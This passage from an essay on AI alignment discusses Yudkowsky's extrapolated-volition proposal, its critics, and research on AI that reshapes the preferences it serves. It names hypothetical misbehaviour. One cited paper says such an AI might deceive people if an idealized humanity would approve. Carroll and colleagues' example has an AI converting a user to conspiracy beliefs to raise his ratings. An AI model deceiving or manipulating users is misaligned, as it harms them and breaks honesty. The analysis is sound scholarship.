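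The programmers have to choose the first method of extrapolation, even if the AI later replaces it with one that people would prefer. This is a problem because, as Yudkowsky admits, different starting methods might lead to different final ones. He suggests that the AI could survey them to see whether one stands out as best, but the programmers would have to supply the first standard for judging them.

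The result could also depend on whether we extrapolate people's wishes before or after finding the ones they share. A contributor to the discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the less they will agree, and suggests finding the shared wishes first. For example, two neighbors might both want a park today, although after long reflection one would want a forest and the other a stadium.

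Some critics reject the goal itself. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) opposes treating alignment (the task of making AI act as people would want) as a search for humanity's hidden goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to help people flourish without assuming that flourishing leads to one coherent end point. Yudkowsky can reply that his AI would act only where it found agreement. But if it found very little, it would leave most decisions open, and less cautious people or machines might make them.

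*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a different worry, that an AI following Yudkowsky's plan would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve. The paper proposes that AI should always have to be honest, accurate, competent and lawful, whatever anyone's idealized self would want. But requiring honesty alone wouldn't have stopped the hospital's recruiter.

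### AI that changes the preferences it serves

An AI that talks to someone every day could influence the order in which they learn things, much as Ana's trustee could. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI whose actions can change how a person rates those actions. In one example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once the AI has made him a believer, he rates it at +100. An AI that tries to maximize the sum of his ratings over more than two steps will always convert him, because his later ratings outweigh the first.

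They compare eight goals that such an AI could have. Each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One is a version of the unanimity rule, which lets the AI act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the AI from acting at all, because the two Bobs disagree completely.

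Another of the eight goals is to serve one privileged set of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's proposal as an example. Someone still has to decide which set is the right one, and the AI might lead the person away from it. Carroll and colleagues give a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy he became.

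Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's ratings might change in exactly the same way if he were learning to love opera, a kind of influence most people would welcome. So the ratings alone can't show whether the influence was legitimate. They doubt that there is a single correct goal when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

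*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on how recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how AI affects people's preferences over time and decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. For an AI tutor teaching students like Ana, measuring this could mean randomly varying the first lesson.
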